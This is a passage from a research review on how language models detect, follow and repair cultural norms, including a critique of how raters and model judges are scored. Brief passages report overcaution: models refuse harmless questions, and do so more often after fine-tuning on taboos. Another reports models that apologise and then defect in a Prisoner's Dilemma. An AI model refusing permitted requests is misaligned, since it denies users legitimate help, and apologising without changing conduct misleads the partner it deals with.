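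Eight of the ten countries use metric units throughout, so a model that always answered in metric units, and in dollars for prices, would score about 74% on units without adapting to the user. A score of 80% would be only about six points above that baseline. Participants who had lived in the relevant country gave the expected unit in 91% of the conversations they checked.

Letting the models reason before answering improved their choice of units. It helped more when the prompt told them to infer the user's background, then answer to suit it. With that instruction, the best model in each family chose suitable units at least as often as it had guessed the right country. Evidently, the larger models could already identify both the user's country and the units used there, but had failed to combine the two. Even with the instruction, a wider gap between the two rates remained in the smaller Qwen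 and Gemma models.

Units are easier to test than social norms because a simple text search can check the answer. CAPRI's results on units can't show how well models adapt to social norms. Models might be even worse at adapting to norms, which also require suitable wording, or they might be better, because a badly worded apology is more likely to offend than a temperature in the wrong unit.

Miao and colleagues tested vaguer expressions that are a little closer to norms, such as whether 6 p.m. is "afternoon" or "evening". Adding two cues to a neutral conversation changed the answers of three of the largest models only 6% to 9% of the time. Because usage varies within each country, there are no correct answers to compare against, and we cannot tell whether the changes brought the models closer to how people there speak.

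### Acting on a norm in conversation

*SocialCC* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) had models role-play encounters between people from different countries. The researchers wrote 3,060 scenarios by hand, covering 60 countries. They took customs and holidays from the Cultural Atlas, the etiquette guide behind the dinner-guest stories described earlier. For values, they used only World Values Survey statements that more than 80% of a country's respondents agreed with.

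One scenario involves three programmers with an urgent deadline: Jim from Thailand, Sasha from Morocco and Mary from the Netherlands. The model being tested plays Sasha, whose goal is to agree a schedule. Another model plays Jim and causes trouble in three steps:

1. Jim suggests working on 27 April. Sasha should notice that this is a problem.
2. Jim hints that the date is special. Sasha should know that it is King's Day, a Dutch national holiday.
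3. Jim proposes that everyone work overtime anyway. Sasha should recognise that Dutch people value their leisure time and find a schedule that respects it.

The last step also scores the model's behaviour. The model gets 3 points for reaching its goal without a cultural conflict, 2 for avoiding the conflict but giving up the goal, 1 for pursuing the goal despite the conflict, and 0 for failing at both.

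| Model | Noticed the problem | Knew the custom | Knew the value | Full marks for behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 58% | 45% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68% | 53% | 41% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 61% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 45% | 29% | 49% |

GPT-4o scored highest of 14 models on knowledge of customs, far above GPT-3.5, but its behaviour was barely better than GPT-3.5's. GPT-4.1 scored best on behaviour, but in 42% of its dialogues it ignored the other person's culture while pursuing its goal.

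Some models noticed problems more often than they knew the custom behind them. Wu and colleagues describe models that did not know chrysanthemums suggest mourning in the Netherlands, but avoided giving them to a Dutch friend because they knew the flowers are associated with death in China. This caution prevents offense here, but it would also rule out flowers in places where they are welcome.

The table is weaker evidence than it seems that models fail to act on norms they know. Its columns concern different things, since the custom in the example is a holiday and the behaviour score depends on a value. By the last step, Jim has also hinted that something is wrong, which a real colleague might not do. The survey statements record personal opinions, not norms. GPT-4o judged the dialogues, including its own, and matched human annotations more than 88% of the time in a sample of 450. All the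 models date from 2023 to 2025, so current ones may do better.

### Writing the norm into the prompt

If a model fails to bring up a norm by itself, one remedy is to supply the norm along with the question. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with two models. A norm generator takes the user's question and lists the norms that apply. A responder, whose parameters stay unchanged, then uses the question and the norms to write the answer. For example, a responder asked about sunscreen can add advice on what to wear in the country the user is visiting.

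The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 turn 610 norms from 124 countries and regions into situations in which someone has yet to act, follows the norm or violates it. They then trained the generator on 1,290 such examples to recover the norm from each situation, so that it would recognise a norm even when someone breaks it.

The main comparison uses 483 questions from SafeWorld, a benchmark that supplies reference norms for each question. Every system uses the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to write its answers. Coverage is the share of answers that contain at least one claim matching a reference norm. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims about norms that match a reference norm, averaged over answers. A model judge scored all the answers, and two people scored the answers to 50 of the questions without knowing which system had written them.

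| Method | Coverage (judge) | Faithfulness (judge) | Coverage (people) | Faithfulness (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responder alone | 52.4% | 31.7% | 51.0% | 27.5% |
| Responder after fine-tuning | 58.8% | 39.1% | 55.0% | 36.5% |
| Untrained generator shown three examples | 74.1% | 49.3% | 75.0% | 47.6% |
| NORMCRAFT | 76.8% | 53.2% | 73.0% | 45.8% |

Written norms helped a great deal. Human scorers rated NORMCRAFT 22 points higher than the responder alone in coverage and 18 points higher in faithfulness. The benefit of training the generator is much less certain. The scorers rated an untrained generator given three examples slightly higher than NORMCRAFT, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

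The generator in the table is a larger model than the responder, so it may have added knowledge that the responder lacked. Another experiment largely rules this out as the whole explanation. When an untrained copy of Qwen3.5-4B wrote the norms for Qwen3.5-4B to use, coverage rose from 52.4% to 75.4% and faithfulness from 31.7% to 47.3%. The model already had the knowledge, but used much more of it when a copy wrote the norms down first. This matches what happened with units in CAPRI.

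The gain did not extend to every benchmark. On 1,885 questions from CultureBank, which draws on descriptions by online communities, the same arrangement lowered coverage from 81% to 70%, perhaps partly because the researchers scored failed generations as zero there. NORMCRAFT left coverage at about 81% and raised faithfulness from 17% to 28%, while fine-tuning the responder raised faithfulness to 35%. Both measures give an answer credit for mentioning a norm, whether or not the advice would suit the person asking.

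### Learning norms from earlier conversations

Written guidance works only if a person or model already knows the norm. People also learn norms by getting them wrong and noticing the reaction. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) tested whether small models can learn in a similar way, in a simulated environment with 1,264 scenarios from China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia.

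The tested model has a social goal and talks to a character played by a larger model. The character grants the goal only if the tested model follows the relevant norm, but does not explain the norm. Afterwards, a judge scores the conversation 1 for following the norm, −1 for violating it and 0 for something in between. The tested model then reads the conversation and its score, writes down the norms it has inferred, and gets the most relevant of these notes in later conversations.

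Six models went through 50 scenarios per culture three times. All six scored higher with this memory than without it, by 0.10 to 0.22 points on a scale from −1 to 1. The best model, Gemma 4 E4B, rose from 0.13 to 0.34. Telling the models to reason step by step about the situation produced a statistically reliable gain in only one of the six. Step-by-step reasoning helped much more in CAPRI, possibly because recalling a unit is easier than inferring an unstated norm during a conversation.

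Part of the gain comes from repetition, because the models were retested on the same scenarios their notes covered. In new scenarios from the same cultures, the notes raised Gemma 4 E4B's score by 0.12 points and Qwen3-8B's by 0.06. The notes also helped when the conversations were in Chinese, French, Japanese and Arabic, where Gemma 4 E4B's score rose from 0.12 to 0.33.

To test whether the models could learn new norms, the researchers reversed some real ones, so that respect for seniors became respect for children. Memory raised Gemma 4 E4B's score from −0.42 to −0.03, a large change, though based on only 15 scenarios. This suggests that memory can supply missing knowledge as well as bring out what a model already has.

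Liu and colleagues also argue that small models infer norms better than they act on them. Within the Gemma and Qwen families, the larger and smaller models wrote notes about equally close to the true norms, so the researchers attribute differences in conduct to how well each model used its notes. The evidence comes mainly from Gemma, where the larger model scored 0.34 and the smaller 0.16. The smaller Qwen model did slightly better than the larger one.

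Real users do not score each conversation. If a chatbot drafts an awkward email that ends a friendship, it will probably never get that feedback. A memory that depends on clear feedback would therefore improve more slowly outside the sandbox, and it might store the wrong lesson from a user who was annoyed about something else.

### How Claude's manner changes with the language

All these experiments use situations that researchers or models made up. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* covers what Claude did in 309,815 real conversations in 20 languages, all involving subjective tasks such as advice about a conflict with a friend. For each conversation, Claude marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, its answer had expressed. The researchers then found which values tended to appear together and condensed them into four scales:

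- Deference or caution: going along with what the user wants, or guarding against harm.
- Warmth or rigor: encouraging the user, or concentrating on accuracy.
- Depth or brevity: explaining at length, or doing only what the user asked.
- Candor or execution: being open about uncertainty, or producing a polished result.

Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, most deferential in Arabic, most rigorous in English and Russian, and most cautious in English. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

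The study measures variation but does not compare it with what speakers of each language expect, so it cannot show whether Claude followed their norms. Warmer feedback in Hindi might be good manners, or it might mean that Hindi speakers hear less about the flaws in their plans. Anthropic does not know how much of the variation is desirable or what causes it, though it suggests uneven training data may contribute.

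The measurements also have limits. The four scales capture only about 15% of the variation in the values. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that the labels were assigned by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which belongs to the model family under study. Anthropic checked the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but does not rule out some remaining bias between languages.

### Does adapting to users stereotype them?

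A model that adapts to a user's culture often has to guess what that culture is. Miao and colleagues warn that too much personalisation can perpetuate stereotypes, "correct" things the user meant, and overlook people who belong to more than one culture. For example, a Korean nurse who has lived in Lyon for thirty years may have a French phone number and shop at Fnac, but a model can infer little from either fact about how she would apologise to her mother-in-law. Zhang and colleagues add that guidance about norms can turn a common practice into an obligation, and that some common practices are discriminatory.

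The test results strengthen this objection. With one cue, models guessed the wrong country about a fifth of the time. Even when they guess correctly, their knowledge of how societies differ is weak, as Eriksson and colleagues found. *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of how models use cultural information, cites work reporting that models also tend to defer to the prompt. An outdated or stereotyped norm in the prompt can therefore easily end up in the answer.

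Models can also be too careful. The 12 models wrongly objected to between 11% and 42% of CulShield's harmless questions in English, and 11 of the 12 did so more often in Chinese. When He and colleagues fine-tuned models on taboos, the models became better at knowing and avoiding them, but also more likely to object to harmless behaviour. Adding training questions based on the World Values Survey reduced this side effect.

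Yet a model that declines to guess still has to give an answer. In CAPRI, when there were no cues and a model named a country, it most often named the United States, and it nearly always gave prices in dollars, which would not suit a user in Mumbai, for example.

The simplest way to address the objection is for the model to ask the user. Zhang and colleagues recommend letting users clarify their circumstances, contest a norm or decline advice based on it. One question is worthwhile if it helps the model write an appropriate condolence letter, but few people would want to state their nationality just to get the temperature.

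Users often say which culture is relevant. When someone writes "I am from Brazil" or asks about a gift for a Dutch friend, the model does not need to infer the culture from a name or an accent. The friend may still not share the usual Dutch associations, so it is better to mention that white lilies can suggest mourning in the Netherlands and let the user decide than to replace them with sunflowers without saying why.

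When the evidence is weaker, the consequences of a mistake matter more. A model can avoid guessing by giving a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. It should be slower to assume from someone's name that she needs her family's permission to change jobs, because a wrong guess would be insulting and even a right one might be unwelcome. When a law is involved, a model can be justified in speaking up even on weak evidence. If a traveller might be about to photograph something that local law protects, an unnecessary warning takes her a few seconds to read, but she could be arrested if the model says nothing.

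## Testing models on dialogues where a norm is broken and repaired

A test that shows a model a single remark leaves out the context and what people do after a mistake. Suppose an employee walks into a meeting late and says the traffic was bad. Whether he has broken a norm depends on who is in the room, whether he apologised first and what he says next. An apology can be too brief, too elaborate or too late. Norms also apply to his manager's response, since a public rebuke may be normal in one office and humiliating in another.

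Dialogues are also harder to score, because one speaker may break a norm while another objects. *NormSAGE* (2022), an early project on finding norms in conversations, therefore had models judge one speaker at a time.

Repair here means what people say or do, such as apologising or explaining, to restore a relationship after a norm violation. In linguists' studies of conversation, such as *Mm, Wat?* (2025), repair means pausing to clear up a mishearing or misunderstanding, which need not involve any offence.

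### Labelling each turn

Li, Subramanian and colleagues (2023), in *NORMDIAL*, had ChatGPT write 4,231 short dialogues in Chinese and English, each with a character who follows or breaks a particular norm. To compile the norms, they started with guidelines from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which list five Chinese norms for each of ten categories, such as apology, request and responding to compliments. ChatGPT extended the list and wrote American counterparts. Native speakers with at least ten years' experience of each culture then corrected the results, leaving 133 Chinese and 134 American norms.

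For each norm, ChatGPT generated settings, expanded each into a fuller situation and wrote a dialogue to fit. In a separate step, it labelled every turn as adhering to the norm, violating it or not relevant to it. The prompt for this step included the norm, so ChatGPT did not have to identify which one applied.

Two annotators checked these labels in 200 dialogues per language, or 2,784 turns in all. In the table, precision is the share of turns ChatGPT flagged as violations that were real ones, and recall is the share of real violations that it flagged. F1 combines the two into one score, with a maximum of 1.

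| | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Precision for violations | 53.6% | 51.2% |
| Recall for violations | 85.6% | 98.8% |
| F1 for violations | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| F1 for adherence | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| F1 for "not relevant" | 0.87 | 0.80 |

ChatGPT caught most of the violations, but nearly half the turns it flagged broke no norm. Many of these false alarms were turns that led up to the violation. If someone complains about a heavy workload and then orders a colleague to take it over, only the order breaks a norm about requests, but a model may also flag the complaint because it leads to the order. The scores may also be slightly too high, because the annotators corrected ChatGPT's labels instead of starting from scratch, and people who work that way tend to leave borderline labels unchanged.

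ChatGPT's dialogues were less natural in Chinese than in English. Raters gave its Chinese dialogues 3.78 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.50 for a small set that native speakers wrote. In English, ChatGPT's dialogues scored 4.41 and the human-written ones 4.15. A model's result on the Chinese half may therefore partly reflect how well it handles unnatural Chinese.

### Estimating the harm and writing a remedy

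A character in NormDial either keeps to the norm or breaks it, and the task ends with the label. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ReNoVi*, added the question of what to do about a violation. Their 9,258 Chinese dialogues cover seven kinds of norm, including requests, criticism and thanks. Fifteen people familiar with Chinese culture, who had first passed an exam on the task, wrote 512 of the dialogues, and ChatGPT wrote the other 8,746. There are four tasks:

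1. Decide which kind of norm a line involves, and whether the line follows or violates it.
2. Estimate the harm. It is high if the violation is likely to upset the other person or damage the relationship, and low otherwise.
3. Write a remedy, by rephrasing the line or advising the speaker to do something else.
4. Justify the remedy, by explaining what was wrong and why the new version is better.

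In one dialogue, an office worker called Wang learns that his desk is number 444 and rudely tells a colleague to change it. The annotation marks this as a high-impact violation. The remedy rewrites the order as a polite question, with the justification that the original was a command and sounded like a complaint. Wang then explains that "four" sounds like "death" in Chinese. Giving him that desk arguably broke a more distinctively Chinese norm than his rudeness did, but none of the seven categories covers it.

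To test detection, the researchers compared GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning, to two smaller models pretrained on Chinese text. They fine-tuned the smaller models on about 300 of the human dialogues, on ChatGPT's dialogues, or on both. They then tested all the models on human dialogues not used in training. GPT-3.5 had an F1 score of 59.4 out of 100 for detecting whether a line violated a norm.

| Fine-tuned model | Human dialogues only | ChatGPT's dialogues only | Both |
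|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-zh | 59.3 | 58.8 | 69.7 |
| RoBERTa-zh | 66.3 | 65.6 | 67.5 |

Adding ChatGPT's dialogues to the human training set raised BERT's score by ten points but RoBERTa's by only one. RoBERTa's gain could easily be chance, since the test had about 150 dialogues. In identifying the kind of norm, BERT scored 27.9 after training on ChatGPT's dialogues alone and 51.4 after training on the far smaller human set. RoBERTa trained on both sets had the best score for estimating harm, 78.3.

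Reviewers disagreed about the answers for 28% of the 1,012 dialogues they checked, and the chief annotator made the final decision on those. Some of the models' errors will therefore be cases where a sensible Chinese reader would have agreed with the model's answer.

ChatGPT was better at fixing a violation once someone had pointed it out. Six annotators judged a mix of human and ChatGPT remedies for 100 violations. They found that 96% of the human remedies and 87% of ChatGPT's solved the problem. ChatGPT correctly explained what was wrong 90% of the time and why its remedy worked 82% of the time, compared with 95% and 88% for people.

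Smaller models made cruder mistakes, even after fine-tuning. In a dialogue set in a café, one student brusquely reminds another about money before leaving. In the human remedy, the student apologises for having to go and offers to pay for the meal. One model instead had the student say they had finished eating and were leaving, then justified this as expressing an apology. A plausible justification is therefore poor evidence that a remedy is good.

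These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since the strongest models in both projects date from 2023. The design of the remedy task matters more for later work. A rewritten request replaces the rude one, so the colleague never hears the rude version and has nothing to forgive. That suits a tool that checks messages before people send them. *Assistive Large Language Model Agents for Socially-Aware Negotiation Dialogues* (2024) uses such a tool in simulated sales talks, where a third model rewrites the seller's offensive lines before the buyer sees them. *SADAS* (2024) describes a similar assistant for two people who speak different languages. But rewriting does not help a person who has already said the rude thing and needs to know what to say next.

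### Dialogues that include the repair

Hong and colleagues built NormGenesis around the repair of broken norms. In its violation-to-resolution (V2R) dialogues, someone breaks a norm, someone notices, and the offender makes amends. The dataset also contains dialogues in which everyone follows the norm and others in which the violation goes unrepaired.

It uses NormDial's ten categories and adds empathy and respect. Each of the 12 categories has ten specific rules, or subnorms, per language, such as "apologise to a superior without excuses", which makes 120 subnorms each for English, Chinese and Korean. For every subnorm, a model wrote ten scenarios of each of the three types, giving 1,200 dialogues per type in each language and 10,800 in total. GPT-4.1 revised the scenarios to match examples that experts had corrected, then wrote the dialogues.

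A language model first wrote the Korean subnorms from South Korean answers to the World Values Survey, then adapted NormDial's norms to produce Chinese and American counterparts. Native speakers or cultural experts checked the results. Starting with the Korean subnorms made some of the others odd. For example, one American subnorm for apologies says that bowing to elders is unnecessary, which few Americans would think to write down. It adds that a sincere tone and eye contact matter more, and its dialogues are about that part, such as one in which a student steps on the principal's foot, laughs and walks away.

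V2R dialogues, in which the violation is repaired, are longer than those in which it is not. They average 16.1 turns in English, 13.5 in Chinese and 12.6 in Korean, compared with 11.6, 10.8 and 11.2 for unrepaired violations. More than 85% of V2R dialogues combine several repair steps, such as an apology, an explanation and an offer to put things right. The usual order of these steps differs between the three languages.

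Every turn has a norm label, a speech act and a short reason. The norm label is adherence, violation or not relevant, as in NormDial. The speech act is what the speaker is doing by saying the line. The ten speech acts are acknowledging, agreeing, disagreeing, apologising, thanking, showing empathy, justifying, suggesting, asking and criticising, with "not applicable" for greetings, changes of subject and similar turns. A model assigned the labels and experts checked them.

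The same speech act can receive different norm labels in different dialogues. In an English dialogue, a pupil who has bumped into his teacher says he didn't mean to and should have been paying attention. This is labelled as justifying and as adherence to the norm. In the Korean dialogue below, justifying is labelled as a violation, where the speaker has not yet apologised and blames somebody else.

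### The wrong sales figures, turn by turn

The subnorm for this dialogue is that an apology to a superior should be immediate and without excuses. Minsu, an employee who put the wrong figures in a sales report, is talking to the company president.

| | What happens | Norm label | Speech act | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The president says last month's figures look wrong and asks whether Minsu checked them. | Adherence | Asking | He raises the problem politely and asks for confirmation. |
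| 2 | Minsu says the accounting team probably changed the data, which confused him too. | Violation | Justifying | He blames another team and avoids responsibility. |
| 3 | The president's face hardens. He asks if Minsu means it was the other team's fault. | Adherence | Asking | He seeks to clarify an apparent evasion. |
| 4 | Minsu sees the president's expression and thinks for a moment. | Not relevant | Not applicable | Nobody speaks. |
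| 5 | Minsu apologises for not admitting the error properly and says it was his mistake. | Adherence | Apologising | He admits the mistake and apologises sincerely. |
| 6 | The president says anyone can make a mistake, tells him to check more carefully and asks if he can correct it now. | Adherence | Showing empathy | He is understanding and looks for a practical solution. |
| 7 | Minsu promises to send a corrected version right away and apologises again. | Adherence | Apologising | He accepts responsibility and promises quick action. |
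| 8 | The president advises him to admit problems immediately in future and help find a solution. | Adherence | Suggesting | He gives advice and explains how to build trust. |
| 9 | Minsu says he will remember that and thanks him. | Adherence | Acknowledging and thanking | He accepts the advice gratefully. |
| 10 | The mood lightens and Minsu hurries to recheck the figures. | Not relevant | Not applicable | This is narration. |

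The violation is Minsu's excuse, not the wrong figures. From the second turn alone, a model could not determine whether he was shifting blame or passing on useful information about the accounts. The fifth turn alone would look like a good apology, with no sign that it came late. The president's question in the third turn connects the two by showing Minsu how his answer sounded and giving him a chance to respond differently.

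ReNoVi would replace the second turn with an immediate apology, so the president would have no reason to frown. V2R keeps the excuse, so Minsu has to apologise for both the excuse and the error.

The labels have some weaknesses. The subnorm is about how a subordinate apologises, so it is hard to see how the president can adhere to it by asking a question. "Not relevant" would fit his turns better, and counting them as adherence makes the dialogue look more norm-abiding than it is. In the original Korean, Minsu's apology also includes a remark that he hadn't meant to make excuses, which is itself a small excuse, but the label does not reflect this. His eventual return to the figures is treated as irrelevant because it is narration, so the labels describe how people talk about putting something right better than whether they do it.

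### Does training on repair help?

Hong and colleagues took their difficult conversations from *ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022), an English collection of 58,137 dialogues in which one speaker brings up bad or dangerous behaviour, such as seeing someone overdose and telling nobody. GPT-3 wrote that speaker's lines, and paid workers wrote the replies, following instructions to ask questions before criticising, show empathy and suggest something better.

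The researchers fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one on NormDial and the other on an equally large sample of NormGenesis with all three types of dialogue. Each copy then wrote the next five turns of 100 conversations in which someone had violated a norm. Raters who did not know which copy had written which continuation preferred the NormGenesis copy 82% of the time and the NormDial copy 18%. They liked the empathy of the NormGenesis continuations, their fit with the context and their handling of repair.

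If each conversation counts once, the margin of error is about eight points either way, so chance cannot explain the result. But V2R was only one of many differences between the training sets. ChatGPT wrote NormDial in 2023, while the newer GPT-4.1 wrote NormGenesis. NormDial's dialogues average seven turns and NormGenesis's about twelve. NormGenesis also has a category for empathy, one of the qualities the raters praised. Any of these differences could make a continuation more appealing.

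Another experiment by Hong and colleagues suggests that the other differences matter. They trained GPT-4o-mini only on dialogues in which everyone followed the norm, so V2R played no part. In an automatic comparison on everyday English conversations, the version trained on NormGenesis still beat the version trained on NormDial 65% of the time. We cannot simply credit V2R with the remaining 17 points, because the two experiments used different conversations and judges.

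The missing comparison is between a model trained on all three types of NormGenesis dialogue and one trained on the same number of dialogues from the same dataset, with extra adherence and violation dialogues replacing V2R. If raters still clearly preferred the first model, repair would be the likely reason.

NormDial may also have been an unusually weak baseline. In some of its dialogues, nobody repairs the violation, so a model trained on them learns that bad behaviour can continue. When a conversation starts badly, more of the same is therefore a reasonable prediction, but raters are unlikely to prefer it.

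These conversations also don't always call for an apology. If a father says he won't get treatment for his sick child, the next speaker should try to change his mind. Because each model wrote all five turns, it could make the father give in, which is easier than persuading a real one. Kim and colleagues put medical problems and immediate danger in a separate class that requires human help, and told their workers that a chatbot's reply could not resolve such situations. If any of the 100 conversations were of this kind, a model that had learned to end with a reconciliation might have written a satisfying continuation that gave poor advice.

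### When the model is the one who offends

A dialogue between Minsu and his president tests whether a model can write or recognise a repair between two characters, not whether a chatbot can make amends after being rude to a user. Apart from the 512 dialogues that people wrote for ReNoVi, a single model wrote both sides of every conversation in NormDial, ReNoVi and NormGenesis, so the offended person reacts as the plot requires. In all three V2R apologies that Hong and colleagues print in full, a senior person objects, a junior person apologises and the senior person relents. Real people may hide their annoyance or refuse to forgive, and sometimes the boss should apologise. Most of the dialogues also have only two speakers. *LoSoNA* (2026), a newer benchmark, covers adaptation to local norms in group conversations.

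Chatbots also break norms themselves. *Cultural Compass* (2026) looks for such breaches in models' replies to users, and distinguishes norms between people from norms between a person and an AI system. Gemini 2 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o all violated norms taken from NormAd, the etiquette test, though less often for Western countries such as the United States and Sweden than for China or South Korea. These results show where a chatbot might need to repair a breach, but not how well it would do so.

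A good apology from a chatbot may also differ from a good apology between people. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared routine, empathetic and explanatory apologies from chatbots that had made a mistake. Users generally preferred an explanation, though their preferences varied with the mistake and the person. Explaining got Minsu into trouble, but a user is not the chatbot's boss and may need to know what went wrong. The findings suggest that a chatbot should not simply copy how an employee apologises to the president.

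Sometimes a chatbot should not apologise, because the user is wrong about manners, for instance when they take a blunt but ordinary phrase as an insult. In a V2R dialogue the offended person is always right, so a model trained on such dialogues sees no examples of polite disagreement. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) studied disagreements about facts, having users challenge the answers of five models in four-turn conversations. Some models almost completely resisted valid corrections, while others readily accepted misleading ones.

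Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, used the Prisoner's Dilemma to test whether an apology leads to better behaviour. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets a lower penalty by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The researchers told two copies of the same model how the previous round had ended, for example that one had defected while the other cooperated. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and then chose its next move.

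The table shows what happened next when a model apologised for having defected against a cooperative partner.

| Model | Model then cooperated | Partner then cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always apologised for defecting and nearly always cooperated afterwards, though their partners often didn't. Claude apologised less consistently, but its apologies in this situation helped predict whether it would cooperate, since it cooperated only 41% of the time when it did not apologise. After both players had defected, Mistral cooperated less often when it apologised (49%) than when it did not (94%). It also apologised when its partner had wronged it. In all 30 such trials where the models knew nothing about earlier rounds, both copies of Mistral apologised and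 then defected.

In a second experiment, a model that apologised could also take on some of its partner's penalty. When GPT-5.5 or Gemini did this after defecting alone, both players went on to cooperate. The same offer from Claude or Mistral did not reliably lead to cooperation.

The researchers assigned the outcome of the previous round, so the models had not really chosen to defect. The models decided for themselves whether to apologise, so the study cannot show that apologising changed what they did next. The study did not compare cultures, but it did check the offender's next action, which the V2R dialogues mostly leave out, as when Minsu's story ends before anyone sees his next sales report.

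## Scoring norm adherence with human raters and model judges

A program can count how often a model cooperates after apologising, but scoring whether the apology was good takes judgement. Researchers usually ask a few native speakers or use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output. Human raters are slow and expensive, so many studies have them check a sample and let the judge score the rest. This is reasonable only if the judge agrees with the human raters, and common measures of agreement can overstate or understate a judge's quality.

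### Choosing the raters and the scale

To check the dialogues in NormGenesis, Hong and colleagues recruited six graduate students from outside the research team, four of them native speakers of Korean and two of Chinese. For each evaluation, the researchers drew 100 dialogues of each type (norm followed, violation repaired and violation unrepaired). The students scored six qualities from 1 to 5, including naturalness, emotional appropriateness and adherence to the norm. GPT-4o scored the same qualities in Korean, Chinese and English, and was the only rater for English in this comparison.

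With only two Chinese raters, one unusually lenient person can shift every average. Graduate students may also expect a different apology than a company president would. Blinding matters most when raters compare systems, and Hong and colleagues hid which model wrote each text in their preference tests. Blinding can't hide the type of dialogue, because raters can see when a character is being rude.

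The judge's instructions included the norm, so its scores measure how well it could apply a given rule, which is easier than identifying what Koreans expect.

### What Krippendorff's alpha measures

Raters can agree by luck, especially if most dialogues are good and nearly everyone gives them a 5. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It compares how much raters disagree about the same dialogue with how much they would disagree if someone shuffled all their scores among the dialogues:

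alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. On a numerical scale, disagreement is usually the squared difference between two scores. Suppose two raters score four dialogues of mixed quality and then four good ones.

| | Dialogue 1 | Dialogue 2 | Dialogue 3 | Dialogue 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed set, first rater | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
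| Mixed set, second rater | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Good set, first rater | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Good set, second rater | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

In both sets, the raters differ by one point on two of the four dialogues, so the observed disagreement is 0.5. In the mixed set, two scores picked at random have an average squared difference of 6.14, which makes alpha 1 − 0.5/6.14, or 0.92. In the good set, that average is 0.43 and alpha is −0.17. Alpha is lower in the good set because the dialogues differ less, even though the raters were equally close in both sets.

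Hong and colleagues report an alpha of 0.81 for the Korean raters and 0.72 for the Chinese raters. By a common convention, 0.8 or more is good, and values between 0.67 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. If each figure covers all three types of dialogue, the blatantly rude ones will have raised it, as in the mixed set. An alpha for the repair dialogues alone would show whether the raters agreed about what makes a good apology.

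A low alpha doesn't always mean careless rating, since members of a culture often disagree about its norms.

### How a correlation of 0.95 can mislead

Hong and colleagues report correlations of 0.928 for Korean and 0.945 for Chinese between GPT-4o's scores and those of the raters. Correlation ignores constant differences, so a judge whose scores were all exactly one point too high would still correlate perfectly with the raters.

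For each language, the judge and the raters each have 18 published averages, one for each of the six qualities in each of the three types of dialogue. A rough check, correlating the two sets of averages, gives about 0.95 in both languages. This is close to the published correlations, which suggests that those also came from averages and not from scores for individual dialogues.

As in the earlier example about singing on a bus, the calculation starts by taking each score's difference from its mean, multiplying the paired differences, and adding up the products. For Korean, this total (the covariance times a constant) is 14.7. Three averages account for 84% of it, all from dialogues where no one repairs the violation.

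| Korean averages | Judge | People | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired violations: adherence to the norm | 1.61 | 1.38 | 8.06 |
| Unrepaired violations: consistency | 2.59 | 2.50 | 3.18 |
| Unrepaired violations: emotional appropriateness | 3.38 | 3.25 | 1.03 |
| The other 15 averages together | 3.8 to 5.0 | 4.1 to 5.0 | 2.42 |

Without those three averages, the correlation falls to about 0.30. The high figure therefore mostly reflects that GPT-4o and the raters both detected rudeness in dialogues written to be rude. The wording of the consistency question probably also raised the correlation. It begins with the premise that the dialogue follows the norm, so a dialogue written to break the norm is likely to score lower.

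Averages also hide how the judge scores individual dialogues. A judge that gave every repair dialogue the same score, however good or bad the apology, could still match the human average for the group exactly.

Each correlation also covers only one language, so neither shows whether the judge favours one language over another. On dialogues where everyone follows the norm, GPT-4o rated the Korean ones more natural than the Chinese ones (5.0 to 4.4), while human raters scored the Chinese ones higher (4.6 to 4.3). The human comparison is rough because different people rated each language, but the disagreement is a reason not to rank languages by the judge's scores.

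The human averages are odd too, because all 36 are exact multiples of 0.125. With 100 dialogues and two or four raters, many values in between are possible, so their absence is very unlikely to be chance. Either someone rounded the averages to the nearest 0.125, or each comes from far fewer ratings than the sample size suggests, perhaps only eight.

### A norm score that is really a label

The largest disagreement between GPT-4o and the raters is about how well the repair dialogues adhere to the norm.

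| Language | Scored by | Norm followed | Broken, then repaired | Broken, not repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | Judge | 4.7 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Korean | People | 4.5 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Chinese | Judge | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Chinese | People | 4.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| English | Judge | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

At first sight, GPT-4o seems to think less of the apologies than people do, and least of all of the English ones. But the judge's instructions define the five points of the scale like this:

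1. Fully violated
2. Partially violated
3. Violation then resolved
4. Partial adherence
5. Full adherence

A 3 is the correct label for every successful repair dialogue, whether the apology is clumsy or perfect. If the judge had labelled them all correctly, its average would be 3. The English average of 3.2 is the lowest in the middle column, but it is also the most accurate because it is closest to 3. The Korean average of 3.8 could mean that the judge gave most dialogues a 4, or that it gave some a 3 and others a 5.

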